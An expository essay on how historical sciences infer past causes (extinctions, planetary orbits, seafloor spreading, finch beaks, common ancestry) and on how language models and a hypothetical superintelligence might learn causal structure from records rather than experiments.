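Researchers who study the past usually propose several rival causes for a puzzling set of traces, such as fossils or layers of rock. They then look for a smoking gun, a further trace that one hypothesis explains better than its rivals. The philosopher Carol Cleland describes this method in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001). She disagrees with Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who argued in 1999 that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them.

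Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, measure the strength of such evidence by comparing how probable each hypothesis makes it. For example, a system that is always in state 0 or state 1 might have a 96% chance of being in state 0 now if it was in state 0 in the past, and a 2% chance if it was in state 1. Finding it in state 0 now would then favor the hypothesis that it was in state 0 in the past by a factor of 0.96/0.02 = 48. By one convention, a factor of 8 counts as strong evidence.

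This factor is always 1 for the forward and reverse models of X and Y. But rival hypotheses about the past usually make different predictions about something nobody has examined yet, so a new kind of trace can distinguish between them.

### How much of the past survives

Cleland expects smoking guns to be common because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, pumice and lava, and a geologist can infer the eruption from any of a huge number of small samples of this debris. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because eruptions depend on many conditions and the absence of any one may prevent them. Similarly, a murderer who wants to leave no evidence must remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, but could have prevented them all by not firing the gun.

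Lewis thought that many separate sets of traces might each be enough, given the laws of nature, to guarantee that an event happened. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that his analysis fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. Cleland does not rely on such a guarantee, since she allows that traces may make a past event only highly probable.

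Traces also become weaker evidence over time. If Sober and Steel's system goes through ten steps like the one above, the factor falls from 48 to 4.5, and after 50 steps it is 1.14, which is almost no evidence. But several descendants of the same ancestor can together provide stronger evidence. If three lineages split from it, evolve separately for ten steps and all end in state 0, their combined factor is 4.5³, or about 91.

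The philosopher Derek Turner put more weight on this loss of information. He also pointed out that physicists can often create new evidence about things too small to see, but nobody can intervene in the past to make it leave more traces. He gave the colors of dinosaurs as an example of something we would probably never know.

Turner admits that he lost this bet in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015). In 2008 Jakob Vinther and coauthors showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny structures whose shape is related to color in living birds. Vinther told The Scientist that everyone thought he was acting on a whim when he first suggested looking for them (*Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*). By 2010 researchers had concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* probably had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Turner still resists general optimism,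 because a few successes don't show how often such discoveries will happen.

Currie (2019), in *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, is more hopeful, partly because researchers don't depend on traces alone. They can also run simulations and compare similar events or species that evolved similar traits separately. For example, biologists have compared kiwis with nocturnal mammals to help explain why kiwis rely on smell more than sight. According to Miyake, in *Adrian Currie, Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Currie also rejects the worries that few new traces will turn up and that historical scientists can't manufacture evidence as experimenters do.

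### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Either the law was slightly wrong or something unknown was pulling on the planet. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed a hidden planet was responsible and calculated where it must be. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

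Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around it. The pull of the other planets explains about 532 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the observed figure is about 575. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies were orbiting inside Mercury's path. Several people reported seeing the supposed planet, named Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and photographs of later eclipses showed nothing large enough to explain the extra movement.

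Some astronomers tried changing the law instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This fitted Mercury but gave the wrong motion for the Moon. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated from his new theory of gravity, general relativity, that the closest point should move by an extra

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

radians per orbit. Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the average of Mercury's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun, and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, which is the missing amount. Einstein had no free number to adjust to make it fit.

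Calculations of Uranus's orbit were off because they left out an undiscovered planet, Neptune, while those for Mercury were off because Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong. Mercury's orbital records alone could not show which kind of error was responsible, because a hidden body with the right mass and orbit would have produced the same movement. Astronomers needed other observations to tell. They could look for the planet, which should have been visible, and they could test general relativity's prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight, as they did during an eclipse in 1919.

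Both anomalies were tiny, and astronomers could detect them only because a few massive bodies determine almost everything else about a planet's motion. In most human affairs, unexplained variation is large enough to hide a discrepancy this small.

### The end-Cretaceous extinction

*Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland, 2011) uses the extinction that killed the dinosaurs as its main example. Before 1980, the proposed causes included disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanoes and a meteorite. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how quickly a thin layer of clay dating from the extinction had formed. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring the iridium in it. Meteoritic dust supplies this metal at a steady rate, so the amount in the clay could show how long the layer took to form.

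The clay had 30 times as much iridium as the limestone above and below it. Most of the Earth's iridium sank into the interior when the planet formed, so the extra iridium had two main possible sources. An asteroid or comet could have brought it, since these typically contain more iridium than the crust does. Volcanoes could also have carried it up from the interior, and enormous eruptions in India produced the Deccan Traps lava fields at about the time the clay formed.

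Geologists then found quartz grains with crossed sets of parallel fractures in the same layer around the world. Such fractures require enormous pressure, and at the time geologists knew of them only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Cleland argues that the iridium and the quartz convinced most scientists that a huge meteorite had struck. The Chicxulub crater in Mexico, which geologists linked in 1991 to the extinction, mattered less, because one crater doesn't show that the effects were global.

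An impact at the right time could still have had little to do with the extinction. Some fossils seemed to show species dying out well before the impact, so paleontologists examined the rock on either side of the boundary in more detail. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant right up to the boundary, where fern spores replace it. Ferns spread quickly over the ground devastated by the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens, so this pattern suggests a sudden catastrophe.

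Radioactive dating has since made the timing much more precise. In 2013 Paul Renne and coauthors dated the impact and the extinction to about 66.0 million years ago and found they were at most about 32,000 years apart. The Deccan eruptions lasted hundreds of thousands of years, before and after the extinction. Two teams dated them in 2019 and disagreed about their pace. One found a large pulse that began tens of thousands of years before the extinction, while the other found steadier eruptions, with about three quarters of the lava erupting afterward.

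These dates do not rule out the volcanoes as the main cause, but climate evidence makes that less likely. In 2020 Pincelli Hull and coauthors estimated from ocean temperatures that at least half of the volcanic gas had escaped well before the extinction. A 2024 study of ancient peat in the United States found that temperatures fell by about 5°C some 30,000 years before the extinction, probably because of the eruptions, but recovered before it happened.

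It is less clear whether the impact would have killed as many species if the eruptions had never happened. This is a counterfactual question about a single event, and researchers can address it only with simulations. Cleland warns in her 2001 paper that simulations are only as reliable as their assumptions. In early climate models of a completely frozen Earth, the ice never melted because the modelers had left out carbon dioxide from volcanoes.

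### Stripes on the seafloor

As lava cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews used this to explain magnetic stripes on the seafloor. They proposed that new seafloor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. The two sides of a ridge should then have matching stripes, and the width of each stripe should be proportional to the time between reversals.

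Geologists could check this because they had dated the reversals separately, using lava on land. The most recent reversal happened about 780,000 years ago. If the seafloor moves 4.5 centimeters a year on each side, the central stripe should end about 35 kilometers from the ridge. A 1966 survey of a ridge in the South Pacific found a nearly symmetrical pattern that matched the dates from land. We would have no reason to expect the symmetry or the match if the seafloor had never moved. Satellites have since measured the plates moving at similar speeds.

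Cleland argues that prediction matters less than explanation in historical science, because most predictions about the past are too vague to be a good test. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, disputes this and adds that some important research isn't a search for a smoking gun. The stripes support him on prediction, because the theory specified a sequence of widths that surveys could have contradicted.

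### Finches in a drought

Evolutionary biologists can sometimes observe a cause as it acts. Peter and Rosemary Grant measured finches on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, for decades. In 1977 a drought left few small seeds, and about 85% of the medium ground finches died. Birds with deep beaks, which can crack large seeds, were more likely to survive. Average beak depth was 9.42 millimeters before the drought and 9.96 among the survivors.

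How much of this increase reaches the next generation depends on heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on:

change in the next generation = heritability × difference between survivors and the original population

The Grants compared parents with their offspring and estimated heritability at about 0.7. Beaks in the next generation should therefore be 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.38 millimeters deeper, an increase of 4%. The Grants found roughly this increase.

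The drought changed the food supply almost as an experimenter would have, but it also changed other things, such as the water supply. Large-beaked birds tend to have large bodies, which might have helped them survive thirst. Later events made this explanation less likely. Heavy rain in 1983 made small seeds plentiful, and birds with smaller beaks then did better. If drought itself favored large birds, average beak size should have increased again in the drought that began in 2003, but that drought favored small beaks. By then a larger species had colonized the island and was eating most of the large seeds.

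### Testing common ancestry

A common ancestor is a hidden common cause of the similarities between its descendants, but similarity alone does not prove that a common ancestor existed. In Sober's best-known counterexample, British bread prices and the sea level in Venice both rose for two centuries for separate reasons. Cleland replies that two rising trends are not improbable enough to need a shared explanation.

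Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, calculate how strongly a shared trait favors common ancestry. In their simplest model, the factor is

1 + [(1 − p)/p] × e^(−2rt)

where p is the chance that a species has the trait, r is the rate at which the trait changes, and t is the time since the species would have split. For a very recent split, the factor is close to 1/p. It is therefore 100 for a trait that 1% of species have, but only 1.1 for one that 90% have. Both factors fall toward 1 as the split becomes more ancient.

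This partly supports Charles Darwin's view that useful traits are almost worthless as evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish have similar shapes because that shape suits swimming, and species that swim would probably evolve it whether or not they were related. But the genetic code is strong evidence of ancestry even though it is useful to every organism, because other codes would have worked. Selection against changes in the code also keeps r low, so the evidence fades slowly.

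In 2010 Douglas Theobald tested whether all life has a single ancestor. The Panda's Thumb's *Common ancestry passes another test. News at 11* (2010) explains that he combined methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees with standard ways of choosing between statistical models. He compared 23 proteins from 12 species, and the data favored a single ancestor over the best competing hypothesis by a factor of at least 10^2,860. A factor of 3 at each of 6,000 independent positions in the proteins would multiply to a number this large.

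Critics objected that the result depended on which rival hypotheses Theobald had considered. They argued that a huge factor in favor of one hypothesis is little evidence against an alternative left out of the comparison. Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf simulated proteins that had no common ancestor but tended to have the same building blocks at each position, as might happen if only certain proteins work. The test still favored common ancestry. Others noted that researchers line up protein sequences to match as closely as possible before comparing them, which makes even unrelated sequences look more alike. The critics accepted common ancestry on other grounds, including the shared genetic code.

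### What laboratories supplied

In most of these cases, researchers relied on mechanisms that scientists had already studied in experiments or could study directly.

| What researchers observed | What experiments had shown | What researchers could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight | Which colors each element absorbs | What the Sun's atmosphere contains |
| Argon trapped in ancient lava | Half of any potassium-40 decays in 1.25 billion years, some of it into argon | When the lava cooled |
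| Pigment structures in fossil feathers | Heat and pressure shrink these structures | How to correct estimates of color |
| Deeper beaks among surviving finches | How selective breeding changes a trait | How much the next generation would change |

Laboratory results apply to stars and ancient rocks only if the mechanisms are the same there. Invariant causal prediction makes the same assumption about its environments. Scientists can sometimes check this assumption. The supernova astronomers saw in 1987 faded at the rate set by the decay of cobalt-56, which has a half-life of 77 days on Earth. Its light had traveled for about 168,000 years, so cobalt-56 decayed at the same rate that long ago and that far away.

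When a prediction based on laboratory knowledge fails, either that knowledge or the description of the distant object may be wrong. From the late 1960s, Raymond Davis detected only about a third of the neutrinos (particles that hardly interact with matter) that physicists expected from nuclear reactions in the Sun. The model of the Sun seemed more likely to be wrong. But in 2001 and 2002, measurements from a Canadian detector that could also detect other types of neutrino showed that the total matched the prediction. About two thirds of the neutrinos had changed type on the way to Earth.

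### Galaxies and black holes

Most large galaxies have an enormous black hole at the center, and its mass correlates closely with properties of the galaxy, such as how fast the central stars move. The galaxy may control how much gas reaches the black hole, or energy from matter falling into the black hole may prevent the galaxy from forming stars. No laboratory experiment shows which effect dominates, so some astronomers have tried causal discovery algorithms.

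*Causa prima* (2023) applied the PC algorithm and concluded that the density at a galaxy's center and the spread of star speeds there affect the mass of its black hole. Jin, Pasquato and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery in Astrophysics*, used data from 101 galaxies to calculate a probability for each of the 1,138,779,265 loop-free graphs on seven variables. In elliptical galaxies, the galaxy seemed to affect the black hole. In spiral galaxies, which still have plenty of gas, the black hole seemed to affect the galaxy.

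This reversal fits existing theories of how galaxies develop, but the evidence is thin. The dataset contains 707 measurements, divided among different types of galaxy. The main analysis assumes no hidden common causes and no causal loops, yet a galaxy and its black hole probably influence each other over billions of years.

Desmond and Ramsey (2025), in *The causal structure of galactic astrophysics*, applied a faster relative of FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, to data on 445,763 galaxies. As a check, they included both distance and apparent size, since a more distant galaxy must look smaller. The large sample reduces chance errors but does not remove selection bias. Surveys record intrinsically faint galaxies only if they are close, so distance and intrinsic brightness correlate in the catalog even though neither affects the other. Desmond and Ramsey recommend the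 method for ruling out unlikely explanations and suggesting new ones, because telling apart the graphs within an equivalence class would require an intervention.

### Why some extinctions are harder to explain

Currie compares two extinctions that people may have caused. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out about 600 years ago, within a few centuries of the first Polynesians settling there. The islands were isolated, so any newly arrived species, such as the Polynesian rat, must have come with people. Currie is confident that people were mainly responsible.

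He is much less sure about the mammoths, giant sloths and other large animals that disappeared from other continents tens of thousands of years ago. The climate was changing dramatically at the time. In North America, wolves and other species arrived along with people, which makes the human contribution hard to isolate. In Australia, estimates of when people arrived differ by tens of thousands of years, so it is unclear how soon after their arrival the extinctions happened.

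Many questions in medicine and economics are more like that of the North American extinctions than that of the moa's extinction. A change in diet or interest rates acts alongside many other causes of similar size, and the resulting illness or unemployment usually looks the same whatever caused it. Laboratory knowledge also helps less, because potassium decays at the same rate everywhere but people and economies respond differently across places and periods.

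## What do AI systems learn about causes from recorded data?

A large language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This training is a form of passive observation because the model doesn't set any variables. But papers, manuals and web forums are full of reports of interventions, such as drug trials, failed recipes and successful repairs, and they often state causal conclusions outright. The forward, reverse and common-cause models all fit a table of observed X and Y values equally well, but only the forward model fits the sentence "when we set X to 2, Y averaged 1.6".

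This gives language models an advantage on the Tübingen pairs. The best methods that analyze the measurements get roughly 70% to 77% of the weighted pairs right. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and coauthors reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, got 97% right from the names of the variables alone. The pairs had been public for years, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers. But it could also have worked out answers from general knowledge, such as the fact that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

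*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) argues that fitting observations, at any scale, cannot guarantee correct answers about interventions. This is true of tables of measurements. The problem applies less to text because text includes the results of experiments. However, it includes only experiments that someone chose to run and write up, and a model cannot request the missing results during training.

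### Reciting causes or finding them

Text can contain the causal assumptions that tables of observations lack. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem. A researcher might use LiNGAM on weather-station data to infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can be trained on an encyclopedia that states the same fact, and it learns a correlation between the words of a question and the words of the right answer. Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models recite causal knowledge like parrots. This would explain why the models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since texts also contain false claims.

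A language model can learn from text that smoking causes lung cancer, just as most people learn it from reading rather than from their own experiments. It is harder to tell whether a model can work out causal relations that nobody has written down. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues that training does more than store claims. It compares training to the method of difference, in which a researcher compares two situations that differ in one circumstance and checks whether the outcome changes. For a language model, the circumstances are the preceding words and the outcome is the next word. By training on a huge variety of contexts, the model learns which changes in wording affect the next word and which do not.

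However, the method of difference works only if nothing else relevant changes at the same time. Experimenters can arrange this, but the people who write a model's training text don't. A model trained on doctors' notes about the invented drug described earlier would learn that "survived" is more likely in notes that say "took the drug", although giving everyone the drug would lower survival. To avoid the mistake, it would need either notes that mention resistance or a trial report. Pietsch accepts that the structure a model learns matches the world only if the training text is suitable.

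Training a model to predict the next word also rewards it for using effects as clues to their causes. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) studies this in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In its simulated data, a rule computes each variable from its direct causes, and then a random error occasionally flips the variable's sign. The variable's effects depend on the flipped value, so they reveal whether a flip happened. Arpit proves that the best predictor of the recorded values uses these effects whenever they appear earlier in the text, and that this makes it worse at predicting what the direct causes alone would produce. Listing causes before effects in the training data didn't solve the problem. Arpit instead proposes training on altered copies of each record, in which everything except the direct causes may change but the correct prediction stays the same.

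Effects are useful clues in diagnosis, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, but it is a mistake to use them to predict what an intervention would do.

### Learning how to experiment

A model could also learn from records how to run experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert in a simulated world with five variables, A to E. The causal graph changed with each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions from these records.

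In the training data, the variable D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent act in new worlds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent experimented and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had worked best so far. It had therefore learned a way to find causes, rather than only memorizing the ones in its training data. But it had to intervene during the test, since watching the new world was not enough.

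Lampinen and colleagues found a similar ability in a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had been trained only to predict text. After seeing a few examples with explanations, the model could use a strategy of experimenting in new cases.

Training can improve a model's strategy for choosing experiments. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a small language model to choose interventions on simulated systems whose causal graph was known, rewarding it for proposing informative experiments. On a system with five variables, its median error in estimating the mechanisms was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method with the same number of experiments. The model learned to intervene almost entirely on the direct causes of colliders, as theory recommends.

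### When the demonstrator knew more

Lampinen and colleagues' agent saw everything that the expert saw. Imitation can go badly wrong when the expert had extra information.

Suppose an infection has two equally common strains, A and B, treated by drugs A and B respectively. Each day, the right drug brings improvement 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. Doctors test for the strain and give the right drug every day, but the records omit the test. In the records, patients who got drug A on the first day always got it on the second, whether or not they had improved. A model that imitates these records has to pick the first drug at random, and then keeps giving it even if the patient gets no better. It uses its own choice of drug A as evidence that the patient has strain A, but only a doctor's choice is evidence of that. On the second day, half of its patients improve.

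The model should treat its own choice of drug as an intervention, which carries no information about the strain. If the patient doesn't improve on drug A, the probability of strain A falls from 50% to 20%, so the model should switch drugs. Switching after a failure and continuing after a success would raise the improvement rate on the second day to 68%.

Pedro Ortega and coauthors analyzed this kind of error in 2021 and called it a delusion. Their remedy is to let the model act and have experts say what they would have done at each point. After drug A fails, the experts would name drug B in 80% of cases, and the model would learn to switch. Ordinary records don't contain this feedback, because the experts never made the model's mistakes.

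Later remedies need less help from experts. In 2022, Gokul Swamy and coauthors proved that learners that practice in the environment can recover from early mistakes, while those trained only on records tend to repeat their past actions. That year, Risto Vuorio and coauthors proposed a method in which the learner infers the hidden information as it acts. In the infection example, it would estimate the strain from how the patient responds.

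Pim de Haan and coauthors showed in 2019 that giving the learner more information can make imitation worse. In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light almost always means the driver will still be braking a moment later, the imitator learns to brake when it is on and may ignore pedestrians. De Haan and coauthors trained a model that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by trying some out or by asking the expert. Both options require information beyond the original records.

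### When experiments and correlations conflict

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested how models respond when given both misleading correlations and experimental results. In each of 50 simulated worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes the two negatively correlated. The models had to use four records from the same world to predict Y after someone sets X.

| Records provided | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
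|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observational, half experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experimental only | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Experimental only, after harder training | 40 | 6 | 4 |

The first row is unsurprising, given the hidden common cause. The second row is more worrying, because the model had experimental results and still got the direction wrong in 19 worlds. Doubling the number of experimental records didn't fix this, but after the observational records were deleted, the model got the direction right in seven of the nine worlds tested. The model could evidently use the experimental records, but the correlation in the observational ones overrode them.

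These models had only 25.7 million parameters and processed strings of numbers, not ordinary text. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still gave the wrong direction in about 32% of worlds with mixed records, compared with 6% with experimental records alone. But its answers often showed no clear effect, and it was right in only 14 of 50 worlds even with experimental records alone. The results therefore show a possible weakness, but it is unclear whether much larger language models have it too.

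### From orbits to forces

A model can predict a system almost perfectly without learning the mechanism behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated records of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' later positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its force predictions.

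Under Newton's law of gravity, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

Orbits alone can't reveal this force, because a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying the true force at two points on each test orbit, so the model only had to work out how the force changed with distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a small version of the test, although they weren't told that the numbers were forces. Newer models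 have since replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a transformer to represent Newtonian forces by making three changes:

1. They entered positions as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their model had to learn which bins were close together.
2. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the model better at recovering from its own small errors.
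3. They let the model see only the last two positions instead of 100.

The third change forced the model to use forces. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

To predict a planet's next position, a model given only the last two positions must work out the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover each quantity from the models' internal activity. The formula explained 99.9% of the variation in force when the model was given two positions, compared with about 90% when it was given 100. It recovered the shape of the ellipse better when the model was given 100 positions.

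The ellipse-fitting model predicted ordinary orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favor it. But it would probably fail if a rocket pushed the planet onto a new path, because the earlier positions would belong to a different ellipse. Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Someone studying an unknown system would not know which limit to impose.

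### What robust agents must have learned

An agent that keeps making good decisions after any intervention on its environment must have learned at least an approximate causal model of it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told which interventions have changed its environment and must then decide without further training. They prove that if it makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions almost always determine the full causal graph of the variables that affect its payoff, along with all their probabilities. If its decisions are slightly worse, they determine an approximate model that may omit weak causes.

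Decisions can reveal an effect. For example, an agent bets on whether a car will start, knowing that a mechanic has either fitted a new battery, with probability q, or disconnected the starter, so that the car can't start. Betting that the car will start is better if q times the chance of starting with a new battery is more than 1/2. If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.625, that chance must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Varying the interventions would reveal other parts of the causal model in the same way.

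The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than anyone has shown a real system can do. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended. It doesn't show how an agent could acquire the causal model. If the training data don't identify the model, as with passive records of X and Y, the agent can't learn it and so can't be robust.

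A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions do change the environment. If an agent can achieve a wide range of goals with up to n steps, its choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

Here δ limits how far the agent's success rate can fall below that of the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to know these probabilities.

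This theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. Richens and colleagues also point out that pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent may plan perfectly without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X within a single time step, but it would need to know this if someone intervened on X or Y.

### How well current models investigate causes

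The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research has examined causal relations expressed in language, while less has examined interventions and counterfactuals. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can investigate simulated systems on their own.

In one part of the test, models answered causal questions after requesting data and running experiments. The best scores were 94% for Claude Opus 5.5, 91% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models guessing without data scored 38% to 58% on similar questions.

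The other part was much harder. A production system, such as a greenhouse, had lost output, and the model could run 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. To pass, it had to achieve at least 90% of the possible improvement and explain the causes mostly correctly. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so the model could not rely on what it had read about greenhouses. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, despite its high score on the questions.

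The table shows how often three of the models found a working remedy, whether or not their explanation was correct.

| Source of difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control changes the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 56% | 39% | 38% |
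| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models are rough, because each comes from only six systems, tested three times. Even so, misleading correlations were clearly not the main obstacle. The strongest models often tested the right controls but missed the dose or combination that would have worked. Models almost always recommended a working remedy once they had tried it, so Chen and colleagues conclude that models need more help choosing and combining experiments.

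## Could a superintelligence learn the world without running experiments?

A superintelligence, an AI far better than any person at almost every kind of thinking, would learn more from existing records than we do, but people disagree about how much more. If it could work out most of science by reading, it might invent new medicines or weapons within days. Running experiments would take longer, because it would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

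### Three views of what intelligence can do

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody, however intelligent, could find out how the human body works just by reading the scientific literature and thinking about it. Finding out would take many experiments on living things, and cells don't grow faster when the experimenter thinks faster. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, but he objects to a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins by email and has working nanotechnology days later.

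Part of that scenario has since come true, and it provides evidence for both sides. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It ran no experiments, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects much more from thinking. In his story *That Alien Message*, the people of a cleverer Earth see stars flicker in a code, one bit per second. After about 4.2 million bits, the flickering stops for ten years. The bits are one frame of a video from another universe, and within three frames scientists have worked out much of that universe's physics. The senders represent us, and the people on Earth represent a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that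 a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

Even in the story, though, people rely on experiments. Before they build anything, they read the senders' physics papers, which report experiments, and then trick the senders' laboratories into making what they need.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that it would still face limits, including missing data and the speed of the physical world. For example, particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better without a bigger accelerator. But he expects the AI to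 find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal tests. In his view, people underestimate AI when they think of it only as a tool for analyzing data, because it could also design and direct experiments.

### The falling apple

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to Yudkowsky that a few frames of a falling apple can't reveal the law of gravity. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a meter apart is only about 3 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. On video, two apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and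 a case to keep out drafts.

The video can't show that gravity weakens with distance either. Gravity gets slightly stronger as an apple falls toward the center of the Earth, but over a one-meter fall this moves the apple only about 0.05 micrometers farther than constant gravity would. A webcam pixel might cover a millimeter, which is 20,000 times as much.

Many other laws would therefore fit the frames. The ground might pull equally on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. titotal showed readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics from software that included neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity. An AI that deduced either theory from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

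Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one titotal mainly attacks. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses the superintelligence would consider, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. The spaceship also helps his case a little, because Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration.

The argument then depends on which hypotheses are simple. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim say that general relativity is hard to calculate with but short to write down, for a mind that already knows the mathematics of curved space. It might take less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. They also argue that apples and grass depend on stable atoms and chemistry, which few simple sets of laws would allow. titotal answers that constant downward acceleration is much simpler and explains the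 frames just as well. The laws are also only a small part of a full explanation of the video, which has to describe a planet, a camera and an apple. A theory with the wrong laws could therefore be shorter overall if it made the rest of the description shorter.

The number of bits a superintelligence observes doesn't by itself determine whether it could learn the world without running experiments. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. At that rate, 30 bits could single out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses. But he also says that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with across the worlds the observer considers possible. titotal compares this to a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on. For the same reason, the million records of X and Y could not distinguish the forward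 model from the reverse model.

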